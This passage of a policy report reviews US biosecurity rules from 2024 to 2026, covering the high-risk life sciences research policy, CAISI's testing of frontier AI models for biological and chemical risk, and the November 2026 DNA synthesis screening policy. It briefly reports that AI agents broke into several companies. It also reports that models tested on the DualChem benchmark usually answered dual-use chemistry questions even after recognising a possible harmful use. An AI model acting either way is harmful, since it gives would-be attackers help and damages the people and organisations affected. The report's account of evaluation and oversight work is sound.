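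The proposal then goes to a new national review board, which is to make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or where national security is at stake, the board can review a project within 30 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants said the rules did not apply.

The policy calls this board an "independent third-party" body, which overstates its independence. Federal funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is independent mainly in that an agency no longer reviews its own projects alone and members must confirm they have no conflict of interest. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

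A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. In line with the May 2025 order, a laboratory can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years if it fails to recognize and report the problem or deliberately files a false statement. The policy relies on scientists to classify their own work, much as the 2024 framework relied on providers to vouch for their own screening. Unlike the providers' statements, a scientist's answer may be checked, and a false one has consequences.

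NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the review board existed and agencies had published detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026. A project that NIH suspended in June 2025 would by then have been idle for about seventeen months, even if the board later found it acceptable.

### Critics and defenders

Officials presented the policy as overdue. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) quotes the agency's director, who had promised strong oversight at his confirmation hearing, calling the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) also stresses the stronger oversight of research that the ban does not cover. The policy's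 basic argument is that the possible benefits of some experiments do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do them anywhere.

The American Society for Microbiology objected to how much research the ban might cover. It said that the policy defined its categories broadly, and that shutting down such research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and better training instead.

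The seven outcomes are broad when read alone. For example, vaccine makers adapt influenza viruses to grow in chicken eggs, which arguably changes the hosts that a virus can infect. The ban should not cover work like this, because it is unlikely to have serious consequences for society and because the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. But the ban's scope then depends heavily on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences", which scientists and their universities have to interpret with their funding at stake. A cautious university may well stop projects that the government would have approved.

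Two specialists in infection prevention made further objections in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending all gain-of-function studies would undermine the main defence against new diseases. His argument overstates the ban, since research in the middle category can still receive funding after review. Brenna Doran, a consultant, thought existing safeguards supported safe science and asked what specific gap another committee would fill.

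Doran's question has a partial answer. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on select agents. The new policy adds penalties, but only for institutions that take federal money, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories. The same article quotes a supporter, health-care consultant Vangie Dennis, who thought the policy reduced risk while still supporting research.

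### AI returns to the text

The July 2026 policy mentions AI only briefly. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it involves designing new forms of biological agent, unless a listed foreign person, institution or country is involved. The full policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory. A team could therefore use a genome model to design a virus without review under this policy, but would need to consider the ban before building it.

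This puts the control at the same point as DNA screening, where a design becomes a physical thing. It also protects a large amount of harmless computational biology. The weakness is that a design can itself be dangerous if someone else can build it. The U.S. Government policy partly reflects this risk, because its definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

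On AI, the policy directs OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but it gives the group no power to approve or stop a project. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor these developments rather than ban funding for biological research that uses AI.

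## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan ask for, and who tests AI models for biological risk?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, eleven weeks after Trump's order on biological research. The plan's last section, "Invest in Biosecurity", is less than a page long. The May order had not mentioned AI, but this section again gave AI as a reason for DNA screening. It predicts that AI in biology will bring new cures and industrial uses, but warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens".

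The plan proposed screening for malicious customers, building better screening tools, and later persuading allies to adopt the same system. Its three recommendations covered screening rules, data sharing and tests of AI models.

The plan has less legal force than an executive order. It lists "recommended policy actions", and its biosecurity section sets no deadlines and provides no money. Agencies that act on a recommendation have to use their existing powers and funds. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector. It gave DNA providers and AI companies no new duties. It did influence agencies, however, and NIST later cited it as a reason for rewriting its agreements with AI companies.

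### The three recommendations

The plan recommended an enforced requirement that every institution receiving federal money for scientific research use DNA providers and synthesis machines with robust sequence screening and customer verification. This is broader than the May order, which covered only life-science funding. A federally funded chemistry department that occasionally orders DNA would fall under the plan's requirement even if it had no life-science grant.

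The plan also called for "enforcement mechanisms" in place of the 2024 framework's voluntary attestation. The May order's penalties applied only to laboratories that buy DNA, and the plan did not specify whether providers would face enforcement too.

OSTP was already due to rewrite the framework, so in practice the recommendation was advice on the new version, which appeared in November 2026. In January 2025, NIST lost its presidential mandate to write screening standards, but the web page for its programme on the subject, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was still up to date in August 2026.

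The plan asked OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for providers to share information about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious. A provider normally sees only its own orders, and if it turns a customer away, it has no routine way to warn its competitors.

Companies have reasons to be careful with this information. An order can reveal a customer's unpublished research, and wrongly reporting a legitimate scientist could damage both the scientist's work and the provider's business. Seltzer and colleagues were still proposing such a network in 2026. It is unclear from public sources whether OSTP held the meetings the plan recommended.

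**Testing AI models.** The last recommendation was to build and update "national security-related AI evaluations", with the work shared among national security agencies, research institutions and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The sentence does not mention biology, and it also appears word for word in the preceding section of the plan, on the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems).

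That earlier section is more specific. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It puts CAISI in charge of testing for these risks in partnership with the companies. It also describes the tests as strategically useful because American models are ahead, so their dangers are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will have later.

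By December 2026, the government had made more visible progress on this recommendation than on any other, partly because the work had begun under Biden.

### Testing under the AI Safety Institute

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up at NIST after Biden's 2023 order. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and separate from the 2023 reporting duty, which a different part of the Commerce Department administered.

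In November and December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered several subjects, including biology, hacking and software development. For biology, the testers asked the models the kind of questions that come up in ordinary laboratory research, such as how to work with a DNA sequence, and compared their scores with those of other recent models.

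Like SecureBio's virology test, these tests measured knowledge, not uplift (how much a model adds to what a person can do). The institutes presented the results as preliminary and did not judge whether either model was safe to release. Still, the reports gave outsiders a government measurement to compare with the companies' own.

The institute was also writing guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models. A second draft, published in January 2025, had an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The guidance, also voluntary, advised developers to anticipate who might misuse a model and how, test for those dangers, and make sure the risk was under control before release.

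### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary safety tests. According to CNAS's annotated text of the memorandum (2024), the tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" (models acting without human direction).

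The institute would do the unclassified work, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the National Security Agency was to test for cyber threats, the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security for chemical and biological threats.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the memorandum's main tasks on biology. The dates below are calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed for each task, and the information about the annual report comes from the CNAS text.

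| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least two frontier models before release, including for help with biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Publish guidance on measuring whether a model could enable biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | 22 April 2025 |
| Convene universities and publishers to write voluntary standards for publishing risky biological models and data | National Science Foundation | 22 April 2025 |
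| Plan future classified tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | 22 May 2025 |
| Support the use of AI for biosecurity, including better DNA screening software | Defense, HHS, Energy and others | 21 June 2025 |
| Start a pilot programme able to run classified biological tests | Energy | 21 July 2025 |
| Report to the president on test results, then every year | AI Safety Institute | 21 July 2025 |
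| Write guidance on the benefits and risks of purely computational biology | OSTP and two other White House offices | 17 April 2026 |

The plan for classified tests had to include safeguards to keep the tests from being mistaken for offensive weapons work. This risk matters in biology because an international treaty bans the development of biological weapons, and a government laboratory that checks whether an AI-designed pathogen would work could look like part of a weapons programme.

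Companies could still decline to take part. The duty to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", according to *White House Issues Memorandum*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 arguably fulfilled that duty before Biden left office.

Every deadline in the table fell after 20 January 2025. One of the CNAS comments noted at the time that meeting deadlines after that date would depend on whether the next administration took up the work.

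### A new name in June 2025

The next administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI and changed its stated purpose. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the change on 3 June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In the statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

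The duties listed in the same statement are much closer to Biden's memorandum than this language suggests. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

That list omits system autonomy, although "such as" indicates that it is not exhaustive. The memorandum's references to privacy, discrimination and civil rights are also gone. In their place, CAISI gained the tasks of assessing rival countries' AI systems, including for possible hidden back doors, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

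The word "demonstrable" implies a focus on dangers that officials can test more than on speculative ones. Biological risk was included even though laboratory evidence was still limited. The administration evidently regarded biological weapons as a core national security problem rather than part of the safety agenda it was trying to drop.

MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That description is fair for biological and chemical testing, and the Action Plan confirmed it seven weeks later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* noted that the plan's provision on testing frontier models matched both the June announcement and the 2024 memorandum.

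### What CAISI has done since

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, its largest publicly announced expansion. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. This brought the number of companies with announced agreements to five.

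NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of how the tests work. CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

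By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. The announcement does not break down the total by subject, so readers cannot tell how many evaluations dealt with biology. It also gives no biological results and no figures for CAISI's staff or budget.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any controls it would impose if a test went badly. The public therefore knows that the government can test leading models for biological risk, but not how often it does so or what it has found.

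*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, urged Congress and the administration to fund NIST and CAISI in proportion to their responsibilities, which had grown a great deal. CAISI was supposed to test American models for several kinds of weapons risk, assess foreign models, help write standards and represent the United States abroad.

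### A published test, in chemistry

The most detailed public result from this work so far concerns chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The article uses CAISI's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had begun a campaign in September to rename AI "super intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026).

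DualChem tests models with realistic questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. The answers could serve either a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier chemistry tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

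Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts, and even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

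Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem addresses only part of that question, because it measures whether a model gives correct answers, not what a novice can do with them. But the finding about refusals does not depend on uplift, and it is useful to a government that relies on companies' own safeguards.

### The end of the 2024 memorandum

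Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, along with all guidance issued under it, on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum had remained in force for more than sixteen months after Biden's executive order ended.

The replacement is about how the military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It tells them to adopt the best commercial models quickly, avoid depending on a single supplier, and ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system the armed forces rely on. The agencies must develop standard test methods, but those are for the AI that the government itself uses. The text does not mention biological or chemical weapons, DNA screening or CAISI, and the agencies it addresses do not include the Commerce Department or HHS.

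The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum called the old one outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns tests for biological weapons. The testing provisions seem to have been lost because they were part of a document that the White House wanted to replace for other reasons, much as the AI order's instructions on DNA screening were lost in January 2025.

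The practical loss is hard to measure. CAISI's voluntary tests could continue because they had a separate basis in the Commerce statement and the Action Plan, but neither document includes the annual report to the president, the Energy Department's pilot programme or the guidance on computational biology. A classified annex to the new memorandum is also due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and could cover biological threats.

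### An order about hacking

Three days before he replaced the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order is the closest the second Trump administration has come to a formal system for examining powerful models before release, but it contains nothing on biology or chemistry.

The order creates a category of "covered frontier models". Officials must develop a classified way to measure how good models are at cyber operations and set a threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the NSA makes the decision, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.

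A developer can then choose to ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported in May that the White House was considering an order that would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony at the last minute that month, reportedly after technology executives objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final order as narrower than the draft. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs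 Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* from EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. But Biden's definition of a powerful model covered help with CBRN weapons as well as cyberattacks, while Trump's depends on cyber ability alone. A general-purpose model that is very good at biology may still qualify, because it will often be good at hacking too, but a specialized biological model would not, however dangerous its designs were.

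The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), which helps to explain its focus on hacking. It was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

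### What ended with mandatory reporting

Before January 2025 the government could learn about a powerful model through the 2023 reporting duty or through the voluntary agreements. Only the agreements survived. The two gave the government quite different things:

| | Reporting duty in the 2023 order | Voluntary agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Any developer above a computing threshold | Those that sign; five announced by May 2026 |
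| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the results of the company's own tests | The model itself, often with reduced safeguards |
| When | From the planning stage | Before release and afterwards |
| Specialized biological models | Covered above a lower threshold | No specialist biology company among the five |
| If a company refuses | It breaks a legal duty | No penalty |
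| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The regular reports never began, so the loss was smaller in practice than on paper. But under the agreements, officials depend on companies to tell them a model exists.

Biological models are probably the most important gap. The order's lower threshold was the only federal rule meant to identify who was training them. Google DeepMind develops biological models, so its agreement with CAISI might cover some of them, but many others come from universities and small companies that have no such agreement. CSIS recommended that CAISI test these models too, including those with no commercial owner.

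There is a good case for voluntary access. An agency that relies on forms and test summaries learns only what a company chose to measure, while an agreement lets government specialists ask a model their own questions with its safeguards off. Companies may be more willing to give such a model to an agency that cannot punish them. NIST argues that the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI. Voluntary cooperation has also produced more evaluations than the reporting duty produced surveys, and it avoids the legal dispute over whether the Defense Production Act allowed compulsory reports.

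Under voluntary testing, cooperation is least certain when it matters most. A company has little to lose by sharing a model that will pass, but it has more to lose if a test might delay an important release, especially if a competitor has not agreed to testing. A developer that never signs an agreement, or signs and later withdraws, has broken no rule. Mandatory reporting would at least have given the government the same minimum information from every large developer, including those least inclined to provide it.

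The administration has continued to prefer voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, it published an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies committed to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord as confirmation that the United States would stick with self-regulation. The audits could fill some of the gap left by the end of the reporting duty, if the auditors examine biological risk and publish their findings.

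In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. The National Academies had recommended a similar "if-then" approach in 2025.

This criticism applies to Biden's system as well as Trump's. A company that reported an alarming test result under the 2023 order could still have released the model the next day. Bringing back the reporting duty would give officials earlier and more complete information, but they would still need to decide in advance which results call for action, and they would need the legal power to act.

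## What does the November 2026 screening policy require?

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order on biological research. The policy made the rules on synthetic DNA stricter, while the government's tests of AI models stayed voluntary. Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, laboratories with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers on a government list.

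The new policy requires outside verification of providers' screening. The 2024 framework also worked through buyers, but it let each provider vouch for its own screening. Synthetic biologist Drew Endy called this change real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news story in *Science*.

### Buyers and suppliers

Everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy from the list, as must subrecipients, such as a second university that does part of the work under the same grant. The AI Action Plan had recommended a wider rule covering every institution that receives federal funding for any scientific research.

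The policy calls the listed companies "Adherent Suppliers". HHS, the health department, will keep the list in coordination with the Department of Agriculture and make it public, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The two departments already share responsibility for regulating select agents. The Johns Hopkins center's earlier list recorded only that a company had attested.

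To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a NIST-verified "screener", a service or system that checks orders for sequences of concern. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records, including its exchanges with customers, for at least eight years. The eight-year minimum restores the period in HHS's 2010 guidance.

Providers can choose any screening tool that has passed NIST's checks. Under the 2024 framework, they could choose their own tools and were to apply NIST's standards where any existed, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

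Providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors can meet the conditions individually or jointly. A reseller that makes no DNA could presumably verify the customer and leave the screening to the manufacturer. Sharing the work should help small companies, which pay more to screen each order.

As NTI points out, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. To sell to federally funded laboratories, those competitors will now have to pass NIST's checks instead of just signing an attestation.

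### What NIST has to do

NIST has the largest share of the work. It must write the standards for screening and verify that screeners meet them. It must also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm, or set of rules, for deciding what belongs on it.

Once the system is running, NIST will red-team both screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary would. NIST is therefore responsible for both the technical standards and the stress tests. Biden's order had split these between NIST and Homeland Security, and Trump's May 2025 order had left them out.

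A single official definition should reduce the disagreements between screening tools that Alexanian and colleagues measured. It also partly addresses Beal and Alexanian's objection to strict enforcement without an agreed list, because suppliers will have an official list to follow.

NIST will have to settle the scientific disputes that the 2024 framework left open, including what to do about genes of unknown function from dangerous organisms. An official answer will make screening more consistent, but a mistake in it could affect every supplier. When each company chose its own software, one might have caught what another missed.

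### Who reports a suspicious order

The 2024 framework relied on the provider to report suspicious orders to the authorities. Under the new policy, the screener will also notify the FBI or another federal authority when it flags an order. Suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve, and NIST will standardize the procedures and timelines.

The direct report matters because a supplier loses a sale when it refuses an order. If the screener is a separate company, the government will know about an alarm even if the supplier ignores it. The protection is weaker if the two belong to the same company, although NIST's tests would still apply to both.

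Direct reporting also makes false alarms a bigger problem. If every false alarm led to a report, the hypothetical provider with 50 a day would file about 12,500 reports on harmless orders in a year of 250 working days. Investigators might struggle to find the few reports that deserved attention. NIST can reduce the number through its definition of a sequence of concern and its reporting procedures, for example by separating routine matches from serious ones.

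### Machines that must refuse

For benchtop synthesizers, the first stage of the 2024 framework focused on sales. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, manufacturers were meant to check, among other things, whether the buyer's institution would help keep the machine away from people who might misuse it. The ability to screen sequences was to follow in October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Manufacturers*, 2024).

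The new policy requires synthesis machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. This is stricter than requiring only the ability to screen, because a machine with that ability could still let its user override a warning. In practice, the machine will submit each sequence a scientist enters for screening and begin synthesis only after the screener authorizes it.

The policy makes an exception for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories have good reasons to keep equipment off the internet, such as protecting confidential designs. But an offline machine cannot check each job with a remote screener, so it needs another safeguard, and the authorities may not learn of a suspicious sequence until later, if at all. The value of the refusal rule will therefore depend partly on how narrowly NIST defines the exception.

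### The same order in late 2027

Suppose the university laboratory that studies antibiotic resistance repeats its order in November 2027. The order is for a 1,500-nucleotide piece of a regulated bacterium's gene for DNA gyrase and 40 pieces of 120 nucleotides each.

The laboratory manager looks up the provider on HHS's public list. The provider verifies the customer and sends all 41 sequences to its screener. Under the first stage of the 2024 framework, the provider had to screen only the one long sequence, although the 40 short ones together contain more than three times as many nucleotides. Any 20-nucleotide primers the laboratory also orders are still below the minimum length for screening.

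The provider's next step depends on how NIST classifies the gyrase gene, which does not cause disease. The September 2024 exemption let providers skip investigating the customer's legitimacy for genes like this. If NIST also exempts them, the provider ships the order and keeps the records until at least November 2035.

If NIST instead counts any sequence specific to a regulated bacterium, the screener flags the order and reports it. The provider then asks about the research and the people doing it. The laboratory has a federal grant and an obvious reason to want the gene, so the provider should be able to fill the order. But a federal agency will have received a report about an ordinary experiment.

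The laboratory could also make the short pieces itself on a new benchtop synthesizer. It would have to buy the machine from a listed supplier, and the machine would need a screener's authorization before making the pieces. These requirements make a new machine much less useful to someone trying to avoid a provider's checks.

The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
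|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for a supplier | The supplier, in a signed attestation | NIST verifies its screener, and HHS lists the supplier |
| Length that triggers screening | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Any order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Sequences of concern | A definition from OSTP, without a list | A list and an algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Check the buyer; built-in screening due in October 2026 | The machine refuses any job without a screener's authorization, with a limited offline exception |
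| Reporting | Providers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Keeping records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Adversarial tests | None required | NIST tests screeners and suppliers |
| Penalties | None specified | False Claims Act liability, loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Review | OSTP planned one every two years | At least every four years |

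The row on length compares two slightly different things. The framework set the size of the window that software had to examine within an order, while the new policy's 50-nucleotide figure is the minimum length of an order that needs screening. NIST's standards have to settle technical questions such as how closely to examine longer orders.

### Penalties

The penalties follow the May 2025 order. A violation can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, immediate loss of funding, and up to five years of ineligibility for further funding. It can also count against the researcher's whole institution.

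Suppose the laboratory manager buys the gyrase gene from a cheaper company that is not on the list and charges it to the grant. Triple damages on one small purchase might be small, although the government could argue that the violation affected a larger payment. The threat to the university's other funding is much more serious. A large research university has many laboratories that order DNA, and any of them could put the institution at risk.

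The public list makes these penalties fairer than they would have been under the 2024 framework. The False Claims Act applies to people who act knowingly, which includes recklessly disregarding the truth. A laboratory that never looked at the list would find it hard to plead ignorance. One that bought from a listed supplier should have a good defence if that supplier's screening later proves inadequate, because the policy does not require buyers to test the screening themselves.

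A funding ban is less of a threat to suppliers that receive no federal grants. The main pressure on them is commercial, since a company that is not on the list cannot sell to federally funded laboratories. The effect on sales depends on how many of the company's customers have federal money.

### The timetable

The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days, according to 王. Counted from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027, consistent with NTI's report that the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

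The policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but it will supersede the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance only once it is fully in effect. Until then, that voluntary guidance still applies to providers. Laboratories also need to check their existing grant terms. For example, the Department of Energy's instruction to use companies that had attested was to apply until the department superseded or cancelled it.

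The framework's 50-nucleotide rule was due on 13 October 2026, and the new policy takes full effect almost exactly a year later. A drawback of this phased start is that it gives providers that had not prepared for the earlier date up to an extra year. Competitors that had prepared can screen short orders voluntarily in the meantime.

A delay makes sense because NIST has to write standards before it can verify any screener, and suppliers need a verified screener before they can meet the conditions for HHS's list. If the buying rule had applied from the first day, laboratories would have had no eligible supplier.

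The policy calls for a review at least every four years, so the first should come by November 2030 if the count starts from the date of issue. A new president will take office before then, in January 2029, when the full system will have been in force for about fifteen months. The new administration will be free to change the system.

### How AI fits in

王 presents the policy as a response to growing concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create. But the May 2025 order behind it does not mention AI, and NTI's outline of the policy's main provisions lists none specific to AI. By contrast, when the Biden White House announced the 2024 framework, OSTP presented it as a way to control AI's dangers so that synthetic biology could benefit from AI.

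Two of NIST's tasks could still improve screening for AI-designed sequences. The first is the algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. A list of known pathogens is of limited use against a design that resembles none of them. In its 2023 guidance, HHS had already called for moving beyond lists of regulated organisms to consider whether other sequences might contribute to disease or harm (Federal Register, 2023). NIST could write an algorithm that accounts for what a sequence is likely to do, although this is hard to predict from the sequence alone.

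The other task is red-teaming. NIST could include AI-designed sequences in its tests and require screeners to improve if they miss too many. NTI wants Congress to write such tests into law, which would give them a firmer legal basis than an executive policy does.

### Will NIST have the money?

NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. CSIS had already urged Congress to fund NIST in proportion to its growing responsibilities for testing AI, and the screening policy adds to them.

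This is the most serious practical objection, because so much of the system depends on one agency. If NIST is late with its standards, it cannot verify screeners, and HHS will have few or no suppliers to list. The White House would then have to postpone the buying rule or leave laboratories with too few places to buy DNA. Less visibly, NIST could verify screeners on time but lack the money to keep testing them or to update the list. Laboratories would still face the full penalties for buying from an unlisted supplier, even though the list had become a less reliable guide to which suppliers screen properly.

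NIST can build on its earlier work preparing test sequences for the 2024 framework and comparing several screening tools. In August 2026, three months before the policy, Mehta and Hopkins described the agency's benchmarks as "maturing" and recommended basing enforceable requirements on them. They also recommended expanding the US industry of third-party screening companies. Verified screeners could create a market for such companies, and many small suppliers would then not have to build and maintain their own software.

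### Machines already in use

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that the rule on benchtop synthesizers covers only new machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and someone could still misuse them. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

A voluntary scheme may not remove many of these machines. A laboratory with a working machine has little reason to replace it with one that needs permission for each job, unless the manufacturer offers a generous price. People who wanted to avoid screening would be the least likely to take part.

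Controlling supplies is a more practical way to limit the misuse of older machines. Manufacturers can continue to restrict sales of the special chemicals that many machines need, as the 2024 framework directed. This limits who can use an older machine, but it does not check what a legitimate user makes with it. It also does not work for machines that run on widely available chemicals.

The problem should shrink as old machines wear out. Banning them would have been faster, but many harmless laboratories would have had to replace expensive equipment, and the White House would have needed another source of legal authority to apply the ban to owners without federal funding.

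### Vague terms and extra work

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy because it will make synthetic DNA harder to misuse, but thought some of its key terms were still vague. His example was the 50-nucleotide minimum, which leaves shorter orders unscreened. The number is clear, so this is a gap in coverage. The offline exception and the reporting of flagged orders are better examples of vagueness, because their effects depend on details that NIST must supply.

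Leaving the details to NIST allows the agency to revise the standards as screening software and AI models improve. The 2024 framework wrote its technical settings into a White House document, which made them clear but awkward to change. However, suppliers have to prepare now for an October 2027 deadline, and they cannot be sure what software or staff they will need until they see the standards.

Esvelt also expected the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, who oversee the safety of biological research at universities and other institutions. Looking up a supplier takes little time, but a university also has to make sure that hundreds of researchers know the rule, that nobody uses a purchasing card to get around it, and that partners who receive part of a grant comply. When a screener flags an order, the provider may ask the biosafety officer to confirm that the research is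 legitimate.

The workload comes partly from the penalties. Because one researcher's mistake can affect the whole institution, a cautious university will probably route all DNA purchases through a central office, even privately funded ones. This would make violations less likely and extend screening to some orders the policy does not cover. It would also slow routine research, where scientists are used to ordering DNA online. CITI Program advises institutions to start working out before the deadlines how the requirements will affect them.

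### Limits that better administration cannot fix

Gronvall was also concerned that the policy applies only in the United States and that it focuses on synthetic DNA, although scientists have many ways to alter an organism's DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. More money and clearer standards would not resolve either concern.

The policy partly addresses the first concern, because a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need a place on the list. Before the policy came out, Mehta and Hopkins argued that such American requirements could spread screening abroad through commercial pressure, without a treaty. That pressure would affect companies that depend on American research customers, but not those that sell only elsewhere.

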